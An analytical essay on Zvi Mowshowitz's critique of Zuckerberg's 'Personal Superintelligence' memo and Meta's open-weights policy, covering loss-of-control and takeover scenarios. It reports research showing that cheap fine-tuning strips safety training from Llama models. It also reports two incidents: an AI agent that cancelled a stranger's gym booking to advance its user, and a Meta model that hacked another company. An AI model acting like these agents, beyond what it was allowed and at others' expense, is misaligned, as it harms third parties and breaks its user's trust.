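# Zvi Mowshowitz on Zuckerberg's "Personal Superintelligence" memo and Meta's changing policy on open weights

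## Meta's case for open weights and Mowshowitz's objections, up to July 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta released its Llama family of AI models for anyone to download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became the most prominent business leader to argue that the best AI should be available this way. On 30 July 2025, he put a condition on that policy in a short memo, "Personal Superintelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the memo. He is a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player who writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter known for very long weekly posts on AI news. He takes seriously the possibility that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and had already been arguing against Meta's release policy for more than a year.

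### What a release of weights involves

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that runs them. Training sets the numbers and accounts for nearly all of the expense. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send queries through an app or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with the hardware can run it and change it.

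Strictly, "open source" means more than open weights. It requires a free licence and enough code and information about the training data to rebuild the system, and Llama does not meet that standard. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, objected that Meta restricts how people may use Llama 2, as *Entrepreneur* reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. In *Case-in-Point*, a thread on the Initiative's forum about Zuckerberg's writing on the subject, one commenter listed what Meta would still have to publish, including the training code, the data-processing code and an account of where the data came from. Zuckerberg and most of the press still use "open source" to mean open weights.

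A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. It can delete its own copy and change the licence, but neither step removes the copies on other people's machines. Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues (2026) list this irreversible spread among the ways open-weight models differ from closed ones, along with the freedom to modify them arbitrarily and use them without oversight. Even a limited release can become public. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, but the weights soon appeared as a torrent on the message board 4chan.

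### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Meta released the model Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which is the fullest statement of Meta's case for open weights. Its main comparison is with Linux, a free operating system that started out behind the proprietary versions of Unix and became the standard.

Zuckerberg began with the benefits to developers. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or distil it (use its output to train a smaller, cheaper one). They can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no supplier can change the model they use or its price. He also said the 405B model cost about half as much to run as GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model at the time. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quoted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), pointed out that this figure holds only for an organisation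 with millions of dollars of dedicated hardware, an engineering team to run it, and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

Zuckerberg next turned to Meta's own interest, and was unusually frank about it. Meta has built its phone apps on Apple's platform and resents Apple's rules and fees. Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way, and thought the surest protection was a free standard that many companies build on. Giving the model away also costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta earns its money from advertising and does not sell access to models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, recorded three months earlier, Zuckerberg had explained that the company tends to open up its infrastructure but keep its products private, including the code for Instagram. Patel asked whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to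 develop, supposing it were safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered. His commercial argument for open weights therefore always depended on their benefit to Meta, even if the model was safe.

In his safety argument, the most ambitious of the three, Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional ones. He argued that openness helps prevent unintentional harm because many outsiders can inspect the system and find its faults. For intentional harm, he distinguished small actors from states. He argued that large institutions with more computing power can hold individuals and small groups in check as long as everyone has models of the same generation, much as Meta uses AI at scale to police its own social networks. He thought spies from hostile states, above all China, would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly deprive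 universities, small companies and allies of access and concentrate power in a handful of firms and governments.

### The reservation of April 2024

Zuckerberg was more guarded in the interview with Patel than in the letter. He said that he had not committed to releasing everything and that nobody should be dogmatic about it. He said Meta would hold a model back if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

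Patel pressed him on what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg declined to name a capability. He said he was more concerned with which bad behaviours Meta could not mitigate once they appeared, and referred to the 18 or 19 categories of harmful content that Meta's systems screen for on its networks. Patel objected that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, a user who has the weights can train it away. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and he agreed that some people acting in bad faith would try.

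This concession seriously weakens the test he had just proposed. Meta can mitigate harm on Instagram because it runs the service, but it doesn't run other people's copies of Llama. By the standard of "what can we not mitigate?", a dangerous capability in an open model would therefore count against release almost as soon as it appeared.

Zuckerberg answered that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than anyone else's. He said that someone who went back a year or two with knowledge of today's security holes could break into nearly any system, and that a very capable AI might be in a similar position. If capable AI spread widely and early, he argued, defenders could find and patch the holes as they went. Patel asked whether biological weapons work like that too, and Zuckerberg replied that he did not know that everything in the world does. He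 suggested leaving certain knowledge out of training and called the matter something to watch. He expected to be able to keep releasing models openly for the foreseeable future.

Mowshowitz liked much of this. In *On Llama 3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, published that month, he judged that Zuckerberg's commitment to openness was large "but not without limit", and suspected that he and Zuckerberg might not differ much about which capabilities would make release unwise. Zuckerberg didn't expect those capabilities to arrive soon. Mowshowitz saw that as a reason for Meta to write down the threshold in advance, which it had not done.

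The July letter disappointed Mowshowitz for the same reason. He wrote that Zuckerberg had sounded like a relative voice of reason in April, but now sounded like a true believer who saw openness as the answer to every question. Mowshowitz also allowed for a more cynical reading, in which Zuckerberg had just decided to release a model and so had every incentive to sound like an unwavering advocate until he decided to withhold one.

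### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz sums up his objection in a heading that he reuses across posts. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, his January 2025 article about a Chinese reasoning model, it reads "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". By July 2026, in *AI #179 Part 2*, he had narrowed the subject to "Open Weights Frontier Models". Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time.

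The first is that users can remove the safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly by fine-tuning it after the main training, and further fine-tuning can undo this. The evidence for this is strong. *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, from Interconnects, a newsletter sympathetic to open models, describes work by researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech and elsewhere in which fine-tuning on 10 to 100 examples bypassed almost all of the content filters on Llama 2's chat version. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that his team could remove the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents.

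The same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune. But OpenAI can shut down a customer's malicious version when it finds one, which Ladish considered the biggest difference between the two cases.

Mowshowitz therefore concluded that an open model is as dangerous as its most dangerous underlying capability, whatever the official version refuses to do. Meta had reported that Llama 3.1 gave "insignificant uplift" to people attempting cyberattacks or trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz gave that result little weight unless the testers had used a version deliberately made unsafe, because an attacker would have such a version.

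His second claim is that release is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can fix it or switch it off after discovering a problem, but the developer of an open model has to find problems before release, using tests that may miss them. Mowshowitz also doubted that society could comfortably adapt afterwards. In his April 2024 post, he argued that containing dangerous models after their release would require every measure needed to prevent that release, plus much more intrusive monitoring, perhaps even of personal computers and phones.

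Despite these objections, Mowshowitz did not oppose the releases Meta had actually made. He thought the direct effect of Llama 3.1 405B would be positive. In April, before it came out, he had put the chance that releasing a model of roughly GPT-4's ability would be safe at between 99% and 99.9%, and higher still given the other open models that would appear anyway. He worried about the precedent and about the help to China. He wanted an upper limit on how capable an open model could be at a given time, and rejected Zuckerberg's choice between a world with open models and a world without any. He had written in April that "everyone sensible is at core talking price", meaning that they disagreed about where to set the limit.

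He also answered the letter's safety arguments one by one. In his view, public scrutiny makes Linux safer because what is safe for its user is usually safe for everyone else, and because people can fix a fault after it appears. Neither holds for a powerful AI whose owner wants to do harm or is willing to put other people at risk. He also argued that Meta can police its networks because it has better tools than spammers do, and that it gives up this advantage by giving them the same model.

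Mowshowitz agreed that the leading laboratories' security against theft was woefully inadequate, and concluded that they should improve it. He quoted Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, who noted that a file of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to guard than an idea, and that a thief keeps a stolen model secret whereas a public release gives it to everyone. Mowshowitz added that if secrets really were impossible to keep, the sensible response would be to prepare to stop anyone from building dangerous models. This seems right, and the argument from theft is the weakest part of the letter. At most it shows that closed weights give no lasting protection against a few very capable states, not that they fail to keep models from criminals and amateurs.

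### What supporters reply

Supporters of open weights rarely dispute that safeguards can be removed. Interconnects accepts this and places the final responsibility on whoever deploys the model. That rule is workable for a company with customers and a reputation, but it does nothing to stop someone who deploys the model to cause harm.

A better reply disputes the claim that "nothing can fix this". The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, argues that once models become dangerous in fields like biology, developers can leave certain branches of science out of the training data. Zuckerberg had raised the same idea with Patel. Restoring knowledge that a model never acquired is harder than removing a refusal, and antirez thinks users couldn't simply supply the missing field themselves, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As Patel worried, a determined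 group could still fine-tune the knowledge back in, but that takes much more than 50 cents and a few minutes. The method is less promising for computer security, where defenders and attackers need the same skill to find flaws. On security, antirez argues the opposite, that the volunteers who maintain open-source software need capable models too and are at a disadvantage if only selected organisations have them.

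Other supporters accept that open weights are dangerous but weigh that danger against larger ones. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models able to give significant help to malicious amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But it also credits open weights with speeding up outside safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do, both of which might lower the chance of an AI takeover that kills most or all of humanity. (Mowshowitz answered in 2026 that developers can give researchers full access to a model's internals without putting the weights online.) Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives an argument based on freedom, that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, whereas a company sets the terms on which people use a closed model.

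That last argument is the only one that Mowshowitz's two claims do not answer. Even if both claims are true, a person might still prefer some misuse to a world in which three or four companies decide what everyone's AI will do. That preference depends on how much misuse there would be. In July 2026, Mowshowitz conceded that the absolute level of capability at which open models become unsafe had "proven higher than I expected", but he maintained that such a level exists.

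### From Llama 4 to the memo

In April 2024, Mowshowitz named Llama 4 as the release that might be worth worrying about. He thought it would probably be fine but wasn't confident. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they weren't very good. Many users found them behind competing models, and Mowshowitz titled his review "Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything".

A dispute over benchmarks made matters worse. Meta had advertised a high position on Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers, but had earned it with a specially tuned version of its Maverick model. The version Meta released lacked this tuning and ranked lower. In a second interview with Patel that spring, which Simon Willison (2025) excerpted, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could rank near the top. He took this as a reason to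 distrust benchmarks and to judge models by how people use Meta's products.

Mowshowitz next attacked those products in a May 2025 post, "Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision". Zuckerberg had spoken in interviews about AI friends and about AI that would run advertising campaigns almost entirely by itself. Mowshowitz thought Meta was preparing to use better AI to hold people's attention and sell to them. This complaint was separate from his objection to open weights and would have applied equally to a closed model.

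Zuckerberg responded to the Llama 4 setback by spending heavily. In June Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It combined Meta's AI teams with researchers hired from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some of them on very large pay packages.

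Two weeks later, on 14 July, the *New York Times* reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta had announced but not released, and developing a closed model instead. According to the newspaper, the talks were preliminary and the change would need Zuckerberg's approval. Meta replied that its position on open source was unchanged, that it had never released everything it developed, and that it expected to keep training both open and closed models. In the memo, published on 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open-sourcing.

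## The July 2025 memo and Mowshowitz's critique of its vision

### The memo

Zuckerberg's memo, which Meta put on its website as *Personal Superintelligence*, is about 600 words long. He began by claiming that over the previous few months, Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable, and concluded that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no example of the improvement and didn't define superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability in essentially every domain.

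Most of the memo concerns what people would do with superintelligence. Two hundred years ago, Zuckerberg wrote, 90% of people farmed to survive, and technology has since freed them to spend more time on science, culture, relationships and enjoying life. He expected AI to continue this trend and produce great abundance. But he thought people's lives would probably change even more because each person would have a "personal superintelligence," an AI that knows its owner well and helps them pursue goals, make things, have adventures and be a better friend. He wrote that people would spend less time in productivity software. Meta already sold glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears, and he expected devices like these to become people's main computers.

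Zuckerberg contrasted this with the plans of unnamed "others in the industry". He said they wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He thought the rest of the decade would probably determine whether superintelligence became a tool for personal empowerment or a force for replacing large parts of society. He gave safety a few lines near the end, including the condition on open source.

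### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz replied the next day in *AI #127*, under the heading "Meta Promises Superglasses Or Something". Much of what he wrote is mockery, and he quoted many other people's posts, but he also made an argument with several steps.

Mowshowitz began with Zuckerberg's claim that Meta differed from its rivals in its aims. He answered that he cared what Zuckerberg would build and what it would then do, including things nobody had intended, not what Zuckerberg believed in building or wanted people to use it for. If Meta gives everyone a superintelligence, Meta can no longer decide what superintelligence is for.

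Mowshowitz objected that someone would use a "personal superintelligence" to automate everyone else's work "whether they like it or not". He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the memo to OpenAI's earlier assurances that it was building AI to complement people, not replace them. Adler thought a company could keep that promise only with extremely restrictive rules on use, and would then lose out to providers without such rules.

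Mowshowitz saw three broad possibilities from there. In the first, people who want to can use their superintelligence to transform the world and overrun anyone who doesn't follow, probably losing control of the AI agents in the process. In the second, the agents are out of human control anyway and rearrange the universe in ways that quite likely kill everyone. In the third, someone intervenes to prevent both outcomes, which he said nobody knows how to do.

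Zuckerberg's future, in which everyone has a superintelligence and mostly uses it for personal projects, isn't among these. Mowshowitz concluded that the memo makes sense only as a description of much weaker technology. He called this Insufficiently Advanced AI, meaning AI that remains a tool, can't automate very much useful work, and can't endanger people or take control of the future from them. He could imagine such a world, but he couldn't see how to get the same result after giving the public an AI that could do all those things.

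### A million personal AIs

Suppose a million people each receive a personal AI that can do any office job better and more cheaply than a human. Nearly all of them use it as Zuckerberg hopes, to write songs or plan holidays, but one tells hers to do the accounts of any business that will pay a tenth of the usual fee.

Businesses switch to her, and the human bookkeepers lose their clients. The bookkeepers can ask their own personal AIs for help, but to match her price they have to let the AI do the accounts. The work is then automated anyway, even though the other 999,999 people had something else in mind.

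Mowshowitz's argument requires very few owners to try this. If each of a million owners independently had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the probability that at least one would try is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. At one in 10,000, about a hundred would try. In practice the figure would be far higher, because a shopkeeper who asks a personal AI to do the shop's accounts is also automating a bookkeeper's job, without meaning to replace anyone. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* quotes Adler making this point, that business owners who receive a personal superintelligence will choose to automate other people's work "if they can".

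The conclusion about jobs depends on those last three words. If the AI is only a good assistant, a bookkeeper who uses it will do better than the AI working alone, and the ambitious owner will find few clients. If the AI is better and cheaper at the whole job, only a ban or a shortage of computing power would stop her.

Zuckerberg argued from that shortage in a much longer essay of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that computing power will always be finite, so it may make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing jobs. Mowshowitz dismissed this in a line, which was too quick. The argument follows the principle of comparative advantage, by which it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if the better worker has something more valuable to do. This could keep some people employed, but it doesn't protect their wages, since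 a bookkeeper could charge no more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same accounts.

Losing control of the future is a further step that needs another premise. Suppose the owner has a competitor. She reads every contract before her AI signs it, while her competitor lets his AI set prices, sign contracts and move money by itself. If the AIs have better judgement than their owners, her checking takes time and introduces mistakes, and she loses business to him. She can stop checking or close down. If the same thing happens in finance, law, politics and war, people may make very few of the decisions even though they still own everything.

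In July 2025, Mowshowitz mostly took this step for granted. He stated the premise a year later in *AI #181*, when he answered the longer essay. He said that if everyone has the same level of superintelligence, anyone who doesn't hand over power to it loses to those who do, even if developers have solved alignment (getting an AI to do what people want) and prevented all misuse.

Mowshowitz asserts this premise more than he argues for it, and it is the weakest part of his case. Competition is not equally fierce everywhere. A country can require a human signature on certain decisions, as long as it can enforce the rule and doesn't fall too far behind countries without such a rule. People also keep businesses going for reasons besides profit. Still, Zuckerberg accepts a version of the premise. He wrote in the 2026 essay that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct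 substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. The same pressure would probably apply to banks and armies.

Zuckerberg's answer is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that one user will dominate the rest. It doesn't help human lawyers, whom nobody in his example would need to hire, or explain how clients would keep control of lawyers much cleverer than they are. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked what good the balance would do if the superintelligences acted together against human wishes.

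The balance also depends on people having roughly equal AIs, and equal access to a model doesn't give them that. Mowshowitz cited figures from the payments company Ramp for business spending on AI in July 2026. The top 1% of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee, while the median business spent $11.95.

### What Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence

Mowshowitz wrote that the memo makes perfect sense if Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" to mean clever tricks with smart glasses, language models and algorithmic feeds. That is not how Zuckerberg defines the word. On the day of the memo, he told investors that superintelligence was coming "sooner rather than later", and Axios, in *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025), gave the definition as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". The memo also begins with AI that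 improves itself, which fits poorly with the narrower meaning.

But the definition makes the memo harder to defend. An AI that surpasses people in every way can do every office job, so Zuckerberg can't both promise it to everyone and present the automation of work as his rivals' plan. His history of farming has the same problem, because he treats automation as the alternative to free time that automation produced. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the AI newsletter Transformer, pointed out in a post Mowshowitz quoted that earlier technology gave people time for creativity by automating work. Most people stopped farming because machines and better methods let a few farmers feed everyone else.

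Zuckerberg might understand all this and have reasons not to write it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thought Zuckerberg had an incentive to redefine "superintelligence" so that people couldn't think about the real thing. Hashim reported a milder explanation, that Zuckerberg was playing down the implications to reassure investors. Max Kesin, a Meta employee, told Hashim that Zuckerberg was "more interesting/thoughtful internally". Mowshowitz leaned towards the view that Zuckerberg simply didn't understand. He cited reports that Zuckerberg, when recruiting researchers, talked about how good a self-improving AI would become at recommending Reels, Instagram's short videos. He didn't think Meta's enormous pay offers, one reportedly over $1 billion, were evidence of a grander ambition, because better feeds and gadgets would be worth that much to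 Meta.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these is right, but the argument about intentions holds either way. If Meta distributes a real superintelligence, the consequences will be the same whether or not Zuckerberg foresaw them.

### Chilson's defence

Mowshowitz also quoted Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, who liked the memo. Chilson compared Meta's plan to the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*. The Primer is an interactive book that teaches a poor girl, adapts its stories to her life, and helps her become a remarkable adult. Chilson called giving everyone something similar "a compelling path toward an abundant future". Replying to a critic, he said the vision was exciting because Zuckerberg knew that users, not he, would do the most interesting things with the technology.

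This argument addresses a common complaint about the memo. Fortune (2025) found the pitch small relative to Meta's spending and asked why Zuckerberg hadn't at least mentioned curing cancer. If Chilson is right, a modest list of uses is not a flaw, because the maker of a general tool can't know what a billion people will do with it. A company that announced the best uses in advance would be engaging in central planning.

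Mowshowitz replied that Chilson was asking whether Zuckerberg or the users would do the interesting things, when a superintelligence would. He agreed that glasses and the Primer would be good to build. But he thought they made a compelling path only if they were the most that superintelligence could do, and if a company could build the Primer without also enabling people to build many other things, which he said it can't.

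The point about other things is a good one, because an AI that can teach any child any subject must be able to understand, explain and plan in every subject. Its owner can use those abilities for something other than teaching. Stephenson's Primer is safe partly because it is a book with one purpose, whereas Meta was promising an AI that would pursue whatever its owner wanted.

Mowshowitz's other reply skips a step. An AI could be capable of doing everything and still wait for instructions, as a skilled architect waits for a client. Users would then decide what happens while the AI did the work, which is close to what Chilson admires. To rule this out, Mowshowitz again needs his premise that, under competition, people who take time to decide for themselves will lose to people who let the AI decide.

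He also wrote that Chilson "could not believe in superintelligence less", but someone can expect superintelligence to exist and still doubt that it would kill everyone. Chilson is certainly sceptical of the danger. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review in Reason of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes their case that superintelligence would kill everyone as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises.

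### If AI stays a tool

Some people think nobody is about to build a superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't challenge this view, because it is about what would follow if superintelligence existed and everyone had it. Newport can agree with every step and still deny that this will happen. But he can't use that denial to defend the memo, because Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

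Mowshowitz has a harder time answering someone who expects AI to surpass people at most work and still do only what its users ask. His idea of Insufficiently Advanced AI doesn't cover this case. He defined it as AI that remains a tool, can't automate much, and can't escape control, but an AI could take over most office work and remain a tool. He would then be right about jobs but would not yet have shown that anyone loses control. The bookkeepers in the example lose their clients to an AI that is good at accounts and perfectly obedient, so his objection to Zuckerberg's contrast with other companies applies to AI well short of superintelligence.

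Later events count somewhat against the expectation of obedience. Mowshowitz described an August 2026 case in which a man in Australia asked his personal agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the first person's place. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. Mowshowitz considered the incident harmless and very funny, but also a clear example of misalignment, since the agent should have told the man that he could only move up the list if somebody else was removed. That month, Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay. AI agents well below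 superintelligence already do things that a careful user would have forbidden. This makes "it will stay a tool" a less safe assumption, but these agents are still far from being unstoppable.

Other critics made the point about automation independently of Mowshowitz. Daniel Reeves drafted AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* before he saw *AI #127*. He called the memo's contrast between Meta and other companies "infuriatingly disingenuous", because people in a free society will automate any valuable work they can. He also thought that a superintelligence for everyone sounded dangerous even if developers solved alignment, and reported that the AI in his Meta glasses was "worse than useless". Hashim agreed that abundance requires automation, whatever Meta's aims. He was more interested in what the memo revealed about Meta, and suspected that researchers were turning down its offers because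 they sensed its lack of vision.

Unlike all of them, Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, treated "superintelligence" as a new marketing name for artificial general intelligence, itself a decade-old promise. *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (Karpf, 2025) didn't discuss loss of control. Karpf worried about Meta's data. Meta knows more than OpenAI or Anthropic about how billions of people behave, so it gains if AI becomes personal, and it has long used such knowledge to keep people clicking whether or not that is good for them. He also expected people to use the technology for harassment and fake pornography, and saw no sign that Zuckerberg had thought about how to prevent it.

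Karpf's criticism doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, so it is the more useful one for readers who share Newport's doubts. Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint about Meta's products in May. Zuckerberg himself supplied some evidence for it on the July earnings call, when he credited better AI recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook that quarter and a 6% rise on Instagram.

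## What the open-source caveat meant for Meta's earlier arguments

Zuckerberg's memo has one sentence about releasing models. He wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing them "and careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't name the concerns or say how capable a model would have to be before Meta held it back.

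Zuckerberg explained a little more later that day, on Meta's quarterly call with investors. Doug Anmuth, a JPMorgan analyst, asked how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and pushed "for even greater returns" on its infrastructure. According to Meta's (2025) transcript, Zuckerberg answered that it hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had always released some models and kept others. But he said some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, so Meta would wrestle with whether sharing them was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors". He also said that real superintelligence would raise a different set of safety concerns. He still expected Meta to be a leader in open models.

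Meta's press office didn't immediately respond when Nolan asked about the memo. Meta had made its "unchanged" statement two weeks earlier, when the *New York Times* reported the talks about a closed model.

In four sentences of *AI #127*, Mowshowitz ironically praised Meta for the caveat, which he treated as the least it could do. He wrote that Zuckerberg, to be fair, did recognise there might be some issues, and that Meta might not open-source a superintelligence the moment it had one. He added that Meta's standards "for making sure they don't get everyone killed" were "rather low", and asked if he could interest anyone in some smart glasses or Instagram ads.

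Mowshowitz didn't call the caveat a reversal or claim that it proved him right about open weights. His earlier posts would have supported a more specific complaint, because in April 2024 he had asked Meta to write down in advance which capabilities would stop a release. Meta did something like this in February 2025, when its Frontier AI Framework ruled out releasing a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic cyber or biological attack. Zuckerberg didn't mention the framework in the memo or in his answer to Anmuth, and Mowshowitz didn't mention it in his reply. A week later, Mowshowitz reviewed OpenAI's new open models at length without discussing Meta's change of policy. Hashim was a little warmer, calling the caveat a "glimmer of foresight" in Transformer.

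### The 2024 letter after the caveat

Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared Zuckerberg's answer on the call with his 2024 letter and found it "notably different". The answer does differ from parts of the letter, but the letter made several separate arguments, and some of them still hold.

Developers still benefit from any model that Meta releases. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on its own records gains just as much if Meta keeps a better model to itself. Zuckerberg's remark about size would limit these benefits to smaller models, but size alone is a poor reason to withhold a model. Llama 3.1 405B was already too big for most people to run, and in the letter he had recommended using it to train smaller models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, more than twice as many, and developers can pay a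 hosting company to run it for them. Size does affect who can run a model without help. The few organisations that can run the largest models include Meta's rivals, so the worry about size is mostly about competitors.

Zuckerberg contradicted himself on competitors. He had written in the letter that AI would remain very competitive, so open-sourcing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. The two statements would be consistent if Meta expected to get far ahead, but in July 2025 it was behind. A company that is behind can still lose by giving its models away, if it pays for the training and a rival uses the result to build a better product. M.G. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, a post on his technology site Spyglass, suggested that Meta had failed to foresee rivals distilling Llama into better models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek may have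 done.

Zuckerberg's claim that giving Llama away doesn't undercut Meta's revenue still held, because Meta had almost no AI sales to protect. On Meta's July 2025 earnings call, its finance chief, Susan Li, said she didn't expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully to revenue that year or the next.

The caveat makes the comparison with Linux harder to defend. Companies could standardise on Linux partly because nobody was holding back a better version. A developer who suspects that Meta keeps its best model for its own apps has the same reason to distrust Meta that Zuckerberg has to distrust Apple. Meta can avoid depending on a rival's AI by building a good closed model, but that doesn't protect other developers.

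Zuckerberg can still argue that outside inspection makes models safer if he limits the claim to weaker models. Letting everyone look for faults makes sense while the faults are minor, but much less sense when one of them might help somebody kill thousands of people. Meta's early wording left room for such a limit. When Llama 2 came out, the company said that opening access to "today's AI models" would let developers and researchers stress-test them, as Fortune (2023) reported. But Meta also argued, in a submission to a US government agency summarised by The Decoder, that closed models often only appear secure because their vulnerabilities can go undetected for a long time. A closed superintelligence would have the same problem, and a missed vulnerability would matter more.

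Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about theft is hard to reconcile with the caveat. If Chinese spies will steal closed weights anyway, Meta can't keep a superintelligence from China by keeping it closed. Zuckerberg could reply that he wants to keep it from criminals and amateurs, or that Meta's security will improve, but he would then have to give up most of the 2024 argument.

The caveat conflicts most with Zuckerberg's argument that sharing models of the same generation keeps power balanced. Unlike the argument about inspection, this one gets stronger as AI improves, because who controls an AI cleverer than any person matters far more than who controls a chatbot that drafts emails. If Meta releases its weak models and keeps the strongest, it shares the models for which concentrated control would do the least harm.

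Zuckerberg could answer that everyone will have the superintelligence through Meta's apps and glasses. People would then have access, but Meta would still decide what the AI refuses to do, what it costs and whose accounts to close. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mocked this gap in a parody that Mowshowitz quoted. In it, Zuckerberg promises personal superintelligence for everyone. When people assume he means open source, he shrugs and says maybe he does and maybe he doesn't, but it will empower people and involve glasses.

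### Safety or commercial advantage

Siegler, in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, doubted that safety was the real reason for the caveat. He found it weird that safety mattered to Meta now but hadn't when most of the industry was angrily objecting to Llama. Meta had certainly heard the objection. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

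Still, both motives already appeared in Zuckerberg's interview with Patel a year earlier, so he didn't invent the safety reason to cover for the failure of Llama 4.

I think it is fair to give the commercial motive more weight in July 2025, because it explains more of what Meta was deciding at the time.

Behemoth was the model whose release was in doubt. According to Mezha.Media, Meta had finished training it but kept delaying the release because engineers doubted that it improved enough on earlier models, which is a concern about quality rather than safety. Zuckerberg also tied the safety concerns to "real superintelligence", which Meta didn't have, while his worry about helping competitors applied to models Meta was already training.

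Later decisions could show more about Meta's motives, but most won't. A company's strongest model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so safety and profit are both reasons to withhold it. A decision is more informative when only one of these reasons applies. If Meta trains a model that is excellent at choosing adverts but useless to a terrorist, and keeps the weights private, the motive is commercial. If a model is worse than rival products but tests show that it could help an amateur make a pathogen, Meta would lose little commercially by releasing it, so withholding it would be good evidence of concern about safety.

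Meta could also publish its test results for each model it withholds. A company that mainly wanted commercial freedom would avoid this, because if the tests found no danger, it would have to explain why the model was still closed. Meta's motives may be mixed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that Meta wanted to keep some pieces of its next models proprietary and to check for new safety risks before any open release.

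### Whether the change counts against the arguments

The caveat doesn't refute the letter, because a company can abandon a sound argument for a bad reason. How much it counts as evidence against each argument depends on what Zuckerberg knows about the subject. He knows better than outsiders whether giving Llama away has helped Meta, so his new doubts are fair evidence against the commercial case he once made. He has no special knowledge of how much open models will help terrorists, or of how dangerous it is for a few companies to control AI, so those arguments are about as strong as they were in 2024.

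An admission of danger is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. The caveat would have gone against Zuckerberg's interest if Meta had still been gaining from openness in July 2025, but by then it may have suited him. Mowshowitz had suspected that the letter suited Zuckerberg too, and anyone who discounts the letter for that reason should also discount the caveat.

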